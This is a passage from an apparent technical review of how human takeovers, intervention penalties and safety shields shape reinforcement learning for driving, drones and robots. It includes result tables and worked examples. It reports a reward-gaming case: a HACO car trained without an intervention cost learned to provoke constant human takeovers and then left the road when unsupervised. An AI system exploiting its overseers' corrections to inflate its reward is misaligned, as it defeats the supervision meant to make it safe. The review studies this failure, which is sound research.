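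All the methods are built on TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm:

- Plain TD3 has no human guidance.
- HI-TD3 follows Saunders and colleagues. A human action replaces the policy's during a takeover and the policy pays a penalty, but it does not copy the human.
- IA-TD3 follows Wang and colleagues and adds copying.
- PHIL-TD3 also has copying and the penalty, and it replays the most useful human actions more often.

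Wu and colleagues used a model of a human driver because real participants would have behaved differently from run to run. The model learned to drive from people in a driving simulator, and fixed rules decided when it took over. This makes the comparison between algorithms fair, but it also removes much of what makes real takeovers difficult to learn from, such as standards that change from one supervisor to the next.

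Wu and colleagues trained each method five times on each task. On the left-turn task, HI-TD3 learned most slowly of the three human-guided methods. IA-TD3 learned faster but levelled off. PHIL-TD3 matched the best final reward of the other methods in fewer than 50 of the 400 episodes. On the motorway task, PHIL-TD3 took 220 episodes to match the other methods' best distance, and HI-TD3 again learned more slowly than IA-TD3.

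Plain TD3 did poorly in training but about as well as HI-TD3 and IA-TD3 in the tests. One possible explanation is that only the other two methods had a human model to take over when the car got into trouble during training. These takeovers let the car drive further and collect more reward in an episode, even if its own policy had not improved. The tests are therefore better evidence than the training curves, and they suggest that replacing actions and penalising takeovers made little difference to how well the car finally drove.

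Each trained policy drove 50 times in each of six scenarios. Some scenarios added random noise to the car's controls, and others added more vehicles of more types. A small robotic vehicle ran the policies on its onboard computer, while the traffic remained simulated. The next table shows the average distance before the car finished or crashed, out of a theoretical maximum of about 21 metres for the turn and 80 metres for the motorway.

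| Scenario | PHIL-TD3 | IA-TD3 | HI-TD3 | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 21.28 | 20.37 | 20.87 | 20.70 |
| Left turn, noise | 21.27 | 19.75 | 20.63 | 20.88 |
| Left turn, more traffic | 21.29 | 19.46 | 19.90 | 20.90 |
| Motorway | 80.15 | 79.26 | 76.27 | 80.11 |
| Motorway, noise | 79.26 | 78.64 | 76.02 | 77.66 |
| Motorway, more traffic | 77.29 | 78.39 | 73.57 | 75.15 |

HI-TD3 and IA-TD3 differ in whether the policy copies the human. Distances were shorter with copying in all three left-turn scenarios and longer in all three motorway scenarios. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 16 metres for HI-TD3 on the ordinary motorway. All three human-guided methods include the penalty, so its presence or absence cannot explain any of these differences.

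The penalty may still have contributed to HI-TD3's slow learning. If HI-TD3 stores the penalty with the human's action, as PHIL-TD3 does, the critic undervalues the correction, and HI-TD3 has no copying to make up for it. Running HI-TD3 without the penalty would have tested this, but Wu and colleagues did not include that version in their comparison.

They also tested poor human driving by replacing a third of the model's demonstrations with random actions, while keeping the conditions for a takeover the same. Across the six scenarios, IA-TD3's average distance fell by 2.1 per cent, PHIL-TD3's hardly changed, and HI-TD3's rose by 3.6 per cent. HI-TD3's improvement may well be chance. Still, it makes sense that a method that doesn't copy the human suffers less from poor corrections, because a takeover is evidence of a problem even if the driver then handles it badly. According to *UniIntervene++*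 (2026), a method called RLIF uses this idea by turning the start of an intervention into a negative reward, so it depends less on near-optimal corrections.

In a harder version of both tasks, the policy received one image at a time rather than two, so it could not infer how fast other vehicles were moving. HI-TD3 and plain TD3 performed much worse, while the two methods that copied human actions were less affected. A penalty can indicate that the policy approached a gap badly, but it can't supply the missing information about the gap. A human action may at least show what usually works.

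The most direct evidence about the penalty comes from an ablation, in which Wu and colleagues removed the copying, the replay rule and the penalty one at a time. They conclude that all three are effective and that the replay rule is crucial to the final performance. However, they present the results as training curves and do not quantify the penalty's contribution. The curves show reward and distance, so they do not show whether the penalty reduced takeovers, which was its purpose.

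### Cars trained without a task reward

Li and colleagues published figures for a car trained without the intervention cost. Their method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), uses a cosine cost and no task reward, and its policy learns values from the human's choices during takeovers.

A person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised the car in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that generates its own roads. The car trained on 50 scenes with traffic, cones and other obstacles, then drove alone in 50 new ones. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. Li and colleagues ran the full method three times and each altered version once. The safety cost in the table is the average number of collisions per test drive.

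| Version | Return | Safety cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| No intervention cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Constant intervention cost | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 40% |

When trained without the intervention cost, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li and colleagues explain that it had learned to make the human take over all the time, because takeovers raised its estimated values. In the tests nobody took over, so it left the road. Training also lowered the value of the actions that the human rejected, but in this run that wasn't enough to prevent the behaviour.

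The methods differ less in safety cost than in success rate because safety cost doesn't account for distance driven. The car that never left its starting point had the lowest safety cost in the table. Per unit of return, which mostly reflects progress along the route, the car without the intervention cost had five to six times as many collisions as the full method.

This is the clearest case of a penalty making a difference, but it is a single run of an unusual method. With no task reward, the human's actions are the main source of value, so a car can gain by provoking takeovers unless the intervention penalty removes that incentive. A car rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions already has a reason to stay on the road, so it might need the intervention penalty much less.

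Another result from the same study supports this reading. Intervention weighted regression copies human actions, gives extra weight to those from takeovers, and has no intervention cost. It completed 64 per cent of the test drives, also in one run. Its safety cost was 3.39, far worse than HACO's, and it used more data. Still, the result shows that a car can learn a good deal from human corrections without being penalised for them.

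Li and colleagues say they repeated so few experiments because human time was limited. The missing comparison would take only ten hours of supervision, with three runs for each of four versions of the method (with and without the intervention cost, and with and without a task reward).

The ablation also does not measure the penalty's effect on the intervention rate, since the tests took place without a human. In training with the full method, the share of steps driven by the human gradually fell. But a policy needs less help as it learns to drive, so the share could have fallen without the penalty. The description of the car trained without the penalty does at least make clear that its driver had to keep intervening.

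As in the left-turn study, human help improved the training more than the final driving. An ordinary reinforcement learning method with a penalty for collisions drove about as well as HACO, completing 82 per cent of test drives with a safety cost of 0.73. But it needed a million training steps and had about 2,770 safety violations along the way, compared with 30 for HACO. When Li and colleagues trained HACO in one CARLA town and tested it in another, it completed 35 per cent of drives after 8,000 training steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning completed the same share, but it needed 500,000 steps and had about seven times as many safety violations in the tests.

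HACO's cars drove more cautiously than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping to low speeds and often yielding at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human corrections. A human who rescues a car usually slows it down, and the policy learns to drive slowly from these examples. The intervention cost could also encourage caution, but the version trained without it never learned to drive, so it can't be used to test this.

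*Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach with HAIM-DRL, which keeps the penalty for takeovers and adds one for sudden manoeuvres that disturb the traffic behind. A model of ordinary car-following predicts how the car's action will change the speed of the vehicles behind it. A supervisor in the car could easily overlook such disturbances.

In MetaDrive, HAIM-DRL completed 85 per cent of test drives with a safety cost of 0.76, compared with 83 per cent and 0.78 for HACO. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The disturbance rate differed far more, at 0.0023 for HAIM-DRL and 0.038 for HACO. Both methods penalise takeovers in the same way, so the comparison gives some evidence about the extra penalty for disturbing traffic but none about the takeover penalty. The human drove for about 7,760 of the 30,000 steps, a little less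 than in Li and colleagues' experiment. A different person was supervising, which could easily account for the gap.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* presents PE-RLHF, the third method in this line. PE-RLHF uses the hybrid mentor's action both as the example to learn from and as the reference for the intervention cost. A better mentor therefore changes both the corrections and the penalties, improving the former, so comparing the whole method with HACO cannot separate the two effects.

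### Interventions on a schedule

The cleanest way to study corrections without a penalty is to make the interventions independent of how the car is driving. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* comes close to this by scheduling its steering corrections. It applies no penalty, and the timing of the interventions contains no information about how well the car was driving, so neither can explain an improvement over a car trained without the expert.

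An intervention penalty can improve driving only to the extent that interventions depend on the driving, so it would be pointless if the expert intervened on a fixed schedule. Suppose the expert intervenes every ten seconds and each intervention deducts 10 points. On a one-minute drive, a careful policy and a reckless one both lose 60 points, so the penalty gives neither an advantage. If the reckless policy crashes after 25 seconds and the drive ends there, it loses only 20 points, so the penalty favours crashing.

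*UniIntervene++* uses a supervisor that itself learns. This second program, the intervention agent, learns alongside a robot's policy and decides when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a human as a last resort. If the intervention rate falls, the policy may have improved, or the agent may have begun to allow behaviour it would once have interrupted. To tell which, a researcher would have to test the policy alone or with a fixed supervisor.

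## Experiments with automatic safety overrides

A safety filter with a fixed rule makes the same decision whenever the policy proposes the same action in the same situation. Its overrides are therefore a more consistent training signal than a driver's takeovers, which vary with the driver's alertness and standards. Researchers can also switch the filter off after training to measure how much the policy depends on it.

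### How a filter checks an action

A filter has to account for more than the next step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Their filter, which they call a shield, therefore accepts an action only if, from every state that could follow, the car can still avoid every failure, whatever happens around it.

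Another of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second, while the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Engineers can compute the whole safe set in advance for a tank, but rarely for a car or a drone. A *predictive* filter instead searches at every step for a sequence of actions that would take the system from its current state to one known to be safe, such as a standstill, while staying within the limits. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a drone filter that plans 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

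If an action fails the check, the filter replaces it. The shield uses a fixed safe action, or the first safe one on a list ranked by the learner's preference. The drone filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Other filters hand control to a backup policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that switches to a rule-based driver when the learned policy is too uncertain. With a backup policy, a penalty based on the size of the correction depends mostly on how hard that policy brakes.

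A filter can also remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does this for lane changes, using the gap, the relative speeds and the fact that a lorry occupies both lanes while it moves across. The policy can choose only from the remaining actions, so there is no override to penalise.

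Consistency also has a mathematical benefit. If the filter's rule doesn't change, the learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, and algorithms that would converge without it still converge. The learner must be able to observe whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open, so Alshiekh and colleagues add the shield's internal state to the learner's input. A human driver's overrides may depend on tiredness, which would be much harder to add to that input.

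Some filters change during training, however. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a study of autonomous racing, the filter ends the episode if the car's heading differs too much from the reference path. The permitted difference grows after a successful lap and shrinks after the car leaves the track, so the same heading may end one episode and not another. A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong, like the filter that underestimates the car's brakes and always stops it too early.

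### Punishing the rejected action

After an override, the learner has to assign a reward to the action that the filter rejected. Alshiekh and colleagues say it can either punish the rejected action or give it the ordinary reward that the replacement earned. The ordinary reward gives the policy no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and a punishment gives it a reason but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to stop. They conclude that the filter has to stay on after training in either case.

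The experiments used small grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in order. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions at a time and wasn't penalised for rejected ones found the best path. The others settled on a worse one. The shield had an exact model of this world and blocked only moves that led to a crash, so the best path required no overrides. The penalty therefore can't have changed which path was best, and must have interfered with learning. On a 9-by-9 grid, however, a robot that ranked three actions reached the maximum reward despite the penalty.

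Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block. With the shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. They did not penalise the car when the shield overrode it, so the result shows the benefit of the shield alone.

### Snakes without their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether a penalty prepares a policy to act without its safety filter, which they call a shield. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or make the other crash. At each crossing, the shield estimated the probability that a move would lead to a collision within the next few steps, and blocked the move if that probability exceeded a threshold. The threshold was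 1 per cent for a strict shield and 50 per cent for a permissive one.

In some versions, the learner also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing the game. The penalty applied to every blocked move at a crossing, including those the snake had not chosen, so the learner received more information than an ordinary intervention penalty provides.

The table shows how many of 1,000 games a snake won after 270,000 training steps when it earned 100 points for winning, which gave it a reason to take risks.

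| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

The snake trained without a shield won most often when tested without one. Training behind the strict shield led to 172 fewer wins, and adding the penalty recovered 78 of them. When tested with the shield, the four snakes won almost equally often, and chance could explain the remaining differences. Results were similar for another snake, which earned more for apples and nothing for making its opponent crash. The penalty and the strict shield together reduced its collisions considerably, but unshielded training still produced the better policy.

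Könighofer and colleagues attribute the plain shield's failure to missing negative rewards. The snake never experiences what follows a blocked move, so a dangerous move can look as good as a safe one. They suggest, more tentatively, that the penalised versions punish moves that might lead to a collision some steps later rather than the moves that immediately cause it, which makes it harder for the learner to work out what to avoid.

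The fixed penalty also fails to reflect differences in risk. In ordinary training, a move with a 2 per cent chance of losing the game incurs an average penalty of 2 points. With the strict shield, the penalty is 100 points, the same as for a move that is certain to lose. A snake trained this way has little basis for choosing between a slightly risky move and a fatal one.

Yet neither explanation fits the permissive shield very well. It penalised only moves that were close to a likely collision, and it let the snake experience the results of many risky moves. When tested without a shield, the snake trained with the permissive shield still won 35 fewer games than the one trained with the strict shield. The difference is small enough that it may be partly due to chance, and the table gives no spread across training runs.

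Lack of practice probably contributed too. A snake trained with a strict shield rarely gets into tight situations, so it learns little about escaping from them. Once the shield is off, a single mistake can put it in a position it has rarely seen. Wang and colleagues' drone had the same problem when it trained on penalties alone and then flew without its expert.

### How large the penalty has to be

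Könighofer and colleagues kept the penalty at 100 throughout, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it by a factor of 1,000 and found a large effect on dependence on the overrides.

Their simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the reference path. Its position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so it could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. The filtered versions combined three changes to ordinary training: the filter corrected unsafe actions, the policy received a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, and each episode started from a state that the filter could keep safe. The ordinary versions had no filter during training, and some had a constant penalty for breaking a limit. They trained each version five times, and the returns below exclude all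 penalties.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| Ordinary, limits penalised | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filtered, corrections penalised | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filtered, corrections penalised | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filtered, corrections penalised | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filtered, corrections penalised | 100 | 202 | 202 |

At a weight of 1, the drone had the highest return with the filter on but lost most of it with the filter off. At a weight of 10, its return with the filter on was about 3 points lower, and it flew equally well on average without it. Returns without the filter still varied widely between runs at a weight of 10 (211 ± 50), and less at a weight of 100 (202 ± 19).

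Every version broke the limits once the filter was off, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. A good return without the filter therefore does not mean that a version flew safely. The ordinary versions probably got higher returns without the filter because breaking the limits let them follow the reference path more closely.

The penalty is also useful when the filter stays on. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes it back, causing jerky motion known as chattering. As the penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 100, measured jerkiness fell from 9.4 to 3.0. However, a constant penalty of 1 for breaking limits reduced it to 3.2 without any filter in training, with some drawbacks.

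Almost all of the safety during training came from the filter rather than the penalty. The filtered drones broke limits in about 0.2 per cent of training steps whatever the penalty weight, compared with 67 to 83 per cent for ordinary training. The few remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits. They did not report how often the filter made corrections, but at high penalty weights returns were equal with and without it, which suggests that its corrections at those weights made little difference to the task.

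The filtered drone with a weight of 10 reached 80 per cent of its final return in a seventh of the training steps that the quickest ordinary version needed. It passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so in a fast simulator the drone would take longer to pass 200. The saving in steps matters when training uses a real drone.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew simulator-trained policies on a real quadrotor, five times each. The filtered version with a weight of 1 scored 316 out of a possible 375 points. Ordinary training scored 312 with a constant penalty for breaking limits and 264 without one. These results support penalising unsafe behaviour in some form much more than they support penalising corrections in particular.

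### Why the size of the correction helps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why penalties based on the size of the correction tend to work better than constant ones. A filter that picks the closest safe action turns many different proposed actions into the same one, which they call *action aliasing*.

Suppose a car is approaching a queue and its filter requires a pedal value of −0.4 or lower, where negative values mean braking. One policy proposes +0.5 and another −0.3. The filter applies −0.4 in both cases, so the cars move identically and receive the same task reward. A constant penalty deducts the same amount from each, so a learner that improves by small adjustments gets no signal that +0.4 is better than +0.5. A penalty equal to the squared correction is 0.81 for the first proposal and 0.01 for the second. It shrinks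 steadily as the proposal approaches −0.4, so the learner is rewarded for each small improvement.

Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier findings that policies trained with proportional penalties often outperform those trained with constant penalties or none. They also study an alternative in which the filter is part of the policy, so that training takes the filter's calculation into account directly. Aliasing does more damage in this design because the part of the training signal that points towards the limit disappears. The design can still match or beat the usual one if a penalty or similar remedy is added.

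### When a filter costs nothing

Several researchers have argued that filtering hinders learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), Gros, Zanon and Bemporad show that replacing actions with the nearest safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning, though they offer a simple fix. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues counter that a suitable filter does not reduce performance in the long run.

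Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. Their *perfect* filter has two properties. It executes only actions after which the system can stay safe for ever, and it never changes an action that already meets this condition. It follows that

$$\max_{a}\,Q(s,\phi(s,a)) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\,Q(s,a)$$

The left side is the best result the policy can get by proposing any action and letting the filter act, and the right side is the best it can get by choosing only among safe actions. They are equal because the policy can take any safe action by proposing it, and no proposal leads to an unsafe one. Since this holds in every state, the best policy behind the filter achieves the same value as the best policy that never fails. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value behind the filter, the filtered policy is also within $\varepsilon$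 of the best safe policy.

The theorem holds without a penalty, but only under demanding conditions. Every episode must start in a safe state, rewards must be bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter may change over time. The same filter must stay on after training. It must also be as permissive as safety allows, which rules out the filter that assumes weaker brakes than the car has. With that filter, a policy can at best become optimal among those that brake too early.

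Defining safety is another difficulty on public roads, because other drivers can nearly always make a collision unavoidable. A perfect filter is therefore possible only under assumptions about how they will behave.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a small simulated three-wheeled robot. In one it drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One safety filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and accepted the action if the robot could come to a stop. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the robot was safe.

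Over five runs per task, the simulating filter prevented every violation. The neural network filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and on the circle task the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return and much faster learning. Training the backup policy took two million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each task, but a designer can reuse the same filter for many tasks as long as the robot and its hazards stay the same.

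### Whether the filter stays on

Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to a policy that keeps its filter, so Könighofer and colleagues' results don't contradict it. The snakes that had trained behind a shield did worse only after losing it, and won about as often as the others with it on. The drones show the same pattern at low penalty weights.

The penalty matters in the case the theorem doesn't cover. Behind a perfect filter, a policy that constantly proposes dangerous actions can earn as much as the best safe policy. A penalty breaks this tie without lowering the best achievable return, because the filter never corrects the best safe policy. A perfectly trained policy would then be safe without the filter too. Real training is imperfect, as the snake experiments show, so a designer who intends to remove the filter has to test the policy without it. SAILR's simulated runners passed such a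 test when their filter planned far enough ahead, but their training ended the record at every override instead of continuing behind the filter.

Choosing the penalty weight with the highest return, which was 1 for the drone, would be risky in a car even if the filter stays in place, because filters also fail. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 dangerous proposals. If the policy makes such a proposal every 10 kilometres, a dangerous action gets through every 10,000 kilometres on average. If a larger penalty reduces the proposals to one every 1,000 kilometres, a dangerous action gets through only every million kilometres, provided that the filter's misses are no more common among the proposals that remain. The drone's loss of 3 points in 214 seems small compared with that improvement.

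### A drifting car

Simulated driving offers a useful warning about reading too much into a falling number of corrections. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a policy to steer a car through a controlled slide at about 60 km/h. The policy chose how tightly the car should turn, and a predictive filter adjusted the choice to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path. The reward contained no penalty for these adjustments. (It did deduct 100 points when the low-level controller could find no way to carry out the plan.)

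The filter made large corrections early in training and much smaller ones later, as one would expect with an intervention penalty, even though the reward did not include one. This was probably because the task reward already penalised the same behaviour, with an extra deduction whenever the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the path. If a study added an intervention penalty to this reward and reported only the decline in corrections, the penalty would appear to have caused an improvement that happens without it.

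With the filter, the car's average sideways deviation was 26 per cent smaller and its average heading error 42 per cent smaller than with a policy trained and tested without one. The filter was also on during the test, so these figures reflect both the policy's learning and the filter's corrections. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing a filter even after training with a penalty for corrections. The drifting car's training had no such penalty, so there is even less reason to expect its policy to work without the filter.

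## Experiments on real vehicles and robots

Unlike a simulated car, a real one needs someone ready to take over during testing as well as training, so the tests mostly count interventions, which the policy was trained to avoid. Real trials also tend to be short because they take up a supervisor's time.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Kendall and colleagues trained and tested the Twizy on the same 250 metres of private road. A takeover ended the episode, so the car earned no further reward. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, because rewarding speed would otherwise have encouraged the policy to keep accelerating.

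One version of the policy learned from raw camera images and another from a compressed description of each image. The researchers compared these with a policy that acted at random and one that drove straight ahead at a constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Disengagements in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 11 |
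| Raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The improvement must have come largely from the takeovers, because the car was otherwise rewarded only for speed, which gave it no reason to follow a bend. The source of improvement is harder to establish in the left-turn simulations, where the task reward already penalised collisions.

The trained car's reliability is much less clear, because Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each policy and the test road was only 250 metres long. If takeovers came at random, a car that needed one every 83 metres on average would still complete the road without any about once in twenty attempts. Showing with the same 95% confidence that a car needs less than one takeover per 47,000 kilometres would require 141,000 kilometres of driving without one.

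Kendall and colleagues also recognise that their reward could teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK. Their Twizy only followed a single lane, so it had no such manoeuvres to avoid. In the simulator they used for tuning, conservative termination, which ends an episode early rather than late, led to a better policy, although they give no figures for this. A strict safety driver may therefore train a better policy than a tolerant one.

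### Predicting disengagements

Kahn and colleagues treated disengagements on the sidewalk as something to predict. Their network, LaND, takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each step of the plan, it estimates the probability $\hat d$ that the supervisor will have switched off the robot's autonomy. The robot compares thousands of plans and looks for the one with the lowest cost

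$$C = \sum_{h}\left(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\|a_{t+h} - g\|^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the steering command, $g$ is the direction of the goal and $\alpha$ sets how much the goal matters. The robot carries out the first command of the best plan, then plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero.

In training, they assumed that a disengaged robot would stay disengaged for the rest of the plan. In an eight-step plan, a robot that hits a hedge at the third step therefore has six disengaged steps, while one that hits it at the seventh has two. The planner chooses the later collision, and by replanning at every step it may find a way to avoid the hedge.

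LaND doesn't penalise interventions during training, because the network learns only to make accurate predictions. The penalty for a disengagement applies when the robot plans, so a designer can change the penalty's weight relative to the goal without retraining. The robot chooses only its heading, so unlike some of the simulated cars, it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still.

Kahn and colleagues compared LaND with behaviour cloning and with a version of Kendall and colleagues' reinforcement learning method that received a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise. All three learned from the same 17.4 kilometres of data and then drove on 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that was not in the training data. LaND averaged 87.5 metres per disengagement, behaviour cloning 13.4 and reinforcement learning 2.0. A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 metres, which neither of the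 other methods ever reached.

Of the three, only the reinforcement learner had an intervention penalty in the strict sense, and it did worst. However, Kahn and colleagues say they could not replicate the earlier methods exactly, partly because many of them add random exploration while collecting data. *AllDayNav* (2026), which trains a robot on a mixture of recorded and new experience, describes overestimated action values as a common problem with such data. Overestimation could explain the reinforcement learner's poor result. LaND drove 44 times as far after learning from the same disengagements, so how a learner uses interventions can matter a great deal.

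Behaviour cloning excluded data from within two metres of a disengagement, so it learned nothing from the failures. LaND outperformed it, which suggests that the failures contained useful information, although LaND also planned ahead, unlike the cloned policy.

In a further test, LaND drove 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, trained on the data from that drive, and drove the same stretch again. Its average distance per disengagement rose from 101 to 218 metres, as disengagements fell from about 13 to 6. The improvement could partly be chance, and the robot had already seen the route before the second drive.

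The supervisor disengaged the robot for collisions and departures from the sidewalk. Identifying these takes little personal judgment, so the distance is a reasonably good measure of how well the robot avoided them. The distance wouldn't show whether the robot passed uncomfortably close to pedestrians.

### Interventions as the only reward

A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has recognised the danger, but the braking may be a poor example to copy. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use this case to argue that a learner should avoid the situations that lead to interventions. Their method uses no task reward, only a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step.

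The −1 penalty applies to the last action the policy carried out before the intervention, so it doesn't lower the value of the human's correction, which the penalty in Wu and colleagues' design can do.

Without a task reward, a parked car gets the highest possible total reward, zero, unless the supervisor intervenes because it isn't moving. The supervisor therefore has to interrupt safe but useless driving as well as unsafe driving.

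Luo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots with simulated supervisors. Each supervisor had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging actions. When the value function rated the supervisor's action clearly above the learner's, the supervisor intervened with a high probability, such as 95 per cent. Otherwise it intervened with the remaining probability, 5 per cent in this example. Another kind of supervisor intervened at random. The table also includes HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections. A score of 100 represents a strong reference policy.

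| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Turning a pen by hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen by hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The walker with a poor supervisor scored 103 when the interventions depended on its behaviour and 19 when they were random. The learning algorithm and the supervisor's skill were the same in both cases, so the timing of the interventions must account for most of the difference. The learner started with ten recordings of expert walking, but a policy that only copied them scored 44.

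The supervisor also needed good judgement. When Luo and colleagues gave the poor walking supervisor a value function based on a weaker policy, the score fell from 103 to 67, and with a very weak policy it fell to 34. A person supervising a car with this method may therefore be a poor driver, but has to recognise good driving.

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best possible value $V^*$:

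$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy that the supervisor uses as a standard, and $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the supervisor's own driving. The supervisor tolerates actions that are up to $\delta$ points worse. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the other two.

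Suppose perfect driving is worth 100 points, the supervisor's standard 95 and the supervisor's own driving 88. With a tolerance of 0.1, disagreement in half of all situations and a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is 5 points. The learned policy then loses at most 5 + 5 = 10 points. For a policy that copies the supervisor, the limit is 12 + 5 = 17 points, because that limit depends only on the supervisor's own driving.

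Luo and colleagues conclude that their method is at least as good as copying, but a smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own driving would not warrant an intervention. In this example, the supervisor can therefore be at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points below the standard, so the theorem doesn't obviously cover supervisors as poor as those in the simulations.

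The proof holds even if the supervisor makes mistakes, as long as bad actions are more likely to cause an intervention than good ones. However, the probability of an intervention must depend on the action in the same way in every situation. The supervisor in the earlier merging example, who misses dangerous merges beside vans, would break this assumption.

The experiments on real hardware used a robot arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. In the other, it had to unfold a piece of cloth, and it succeeded in 95 per cent of trials after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, which leaves little time for a mistake to develop. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up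 to about 14 per cent, which would be far too high for a car.

### Takeovers as labels on campus roads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, uses no task reward. When a human is in control, training moves the estimated value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the policy's rejected action towards −1. At every step, training also moves each action's value towards the discounted value of what follows, so these +1 and −1 targets also affect the values of actions in earlier situations.

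The −1 is a target for the rejected action's entire value, not a deduction from its reward, so it isn't strictly an intervention penalty. Labels and penalties both discourage the rejected action, but they can affect earlier actions differently.

Suppose again that the policy accelerates towards another vehicle and the human brakes. With a discount factor of 0.95, and leaving aside a bonus for varied behaviour, the target for the previous action is −0.95 while the policy would still accelerate, and +0.95 once it has learned to brake. Getting too close to the other vehicle then counts as good, because the policy would brake. The labels train the policy to copy the human's correction, but once it does, they no longer discourage situations that need one.

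A late takeover can also produce contradictory labels. If the policy is already proposing to brake when the human brakes, almost the same action gets both +1 and −1, which average to zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues first compared H-DSAC with other methods in the MetaDrive simulator, using 20 scenes for training and 10 new scenes for testing. H-DSAC builds on DSAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. PVP uses the same +1 and −1 labels as H-DSAC but estimates a single value for each action instead of a range of possible values. Safety cost is the number of collisions, in total for training and per drive for testing.

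| Method | Human-driven steps | Total steps | Safety cost in training | Test success | Safety cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 77% | 0.47 |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 30% | 2.10 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 70% | 4.00 |
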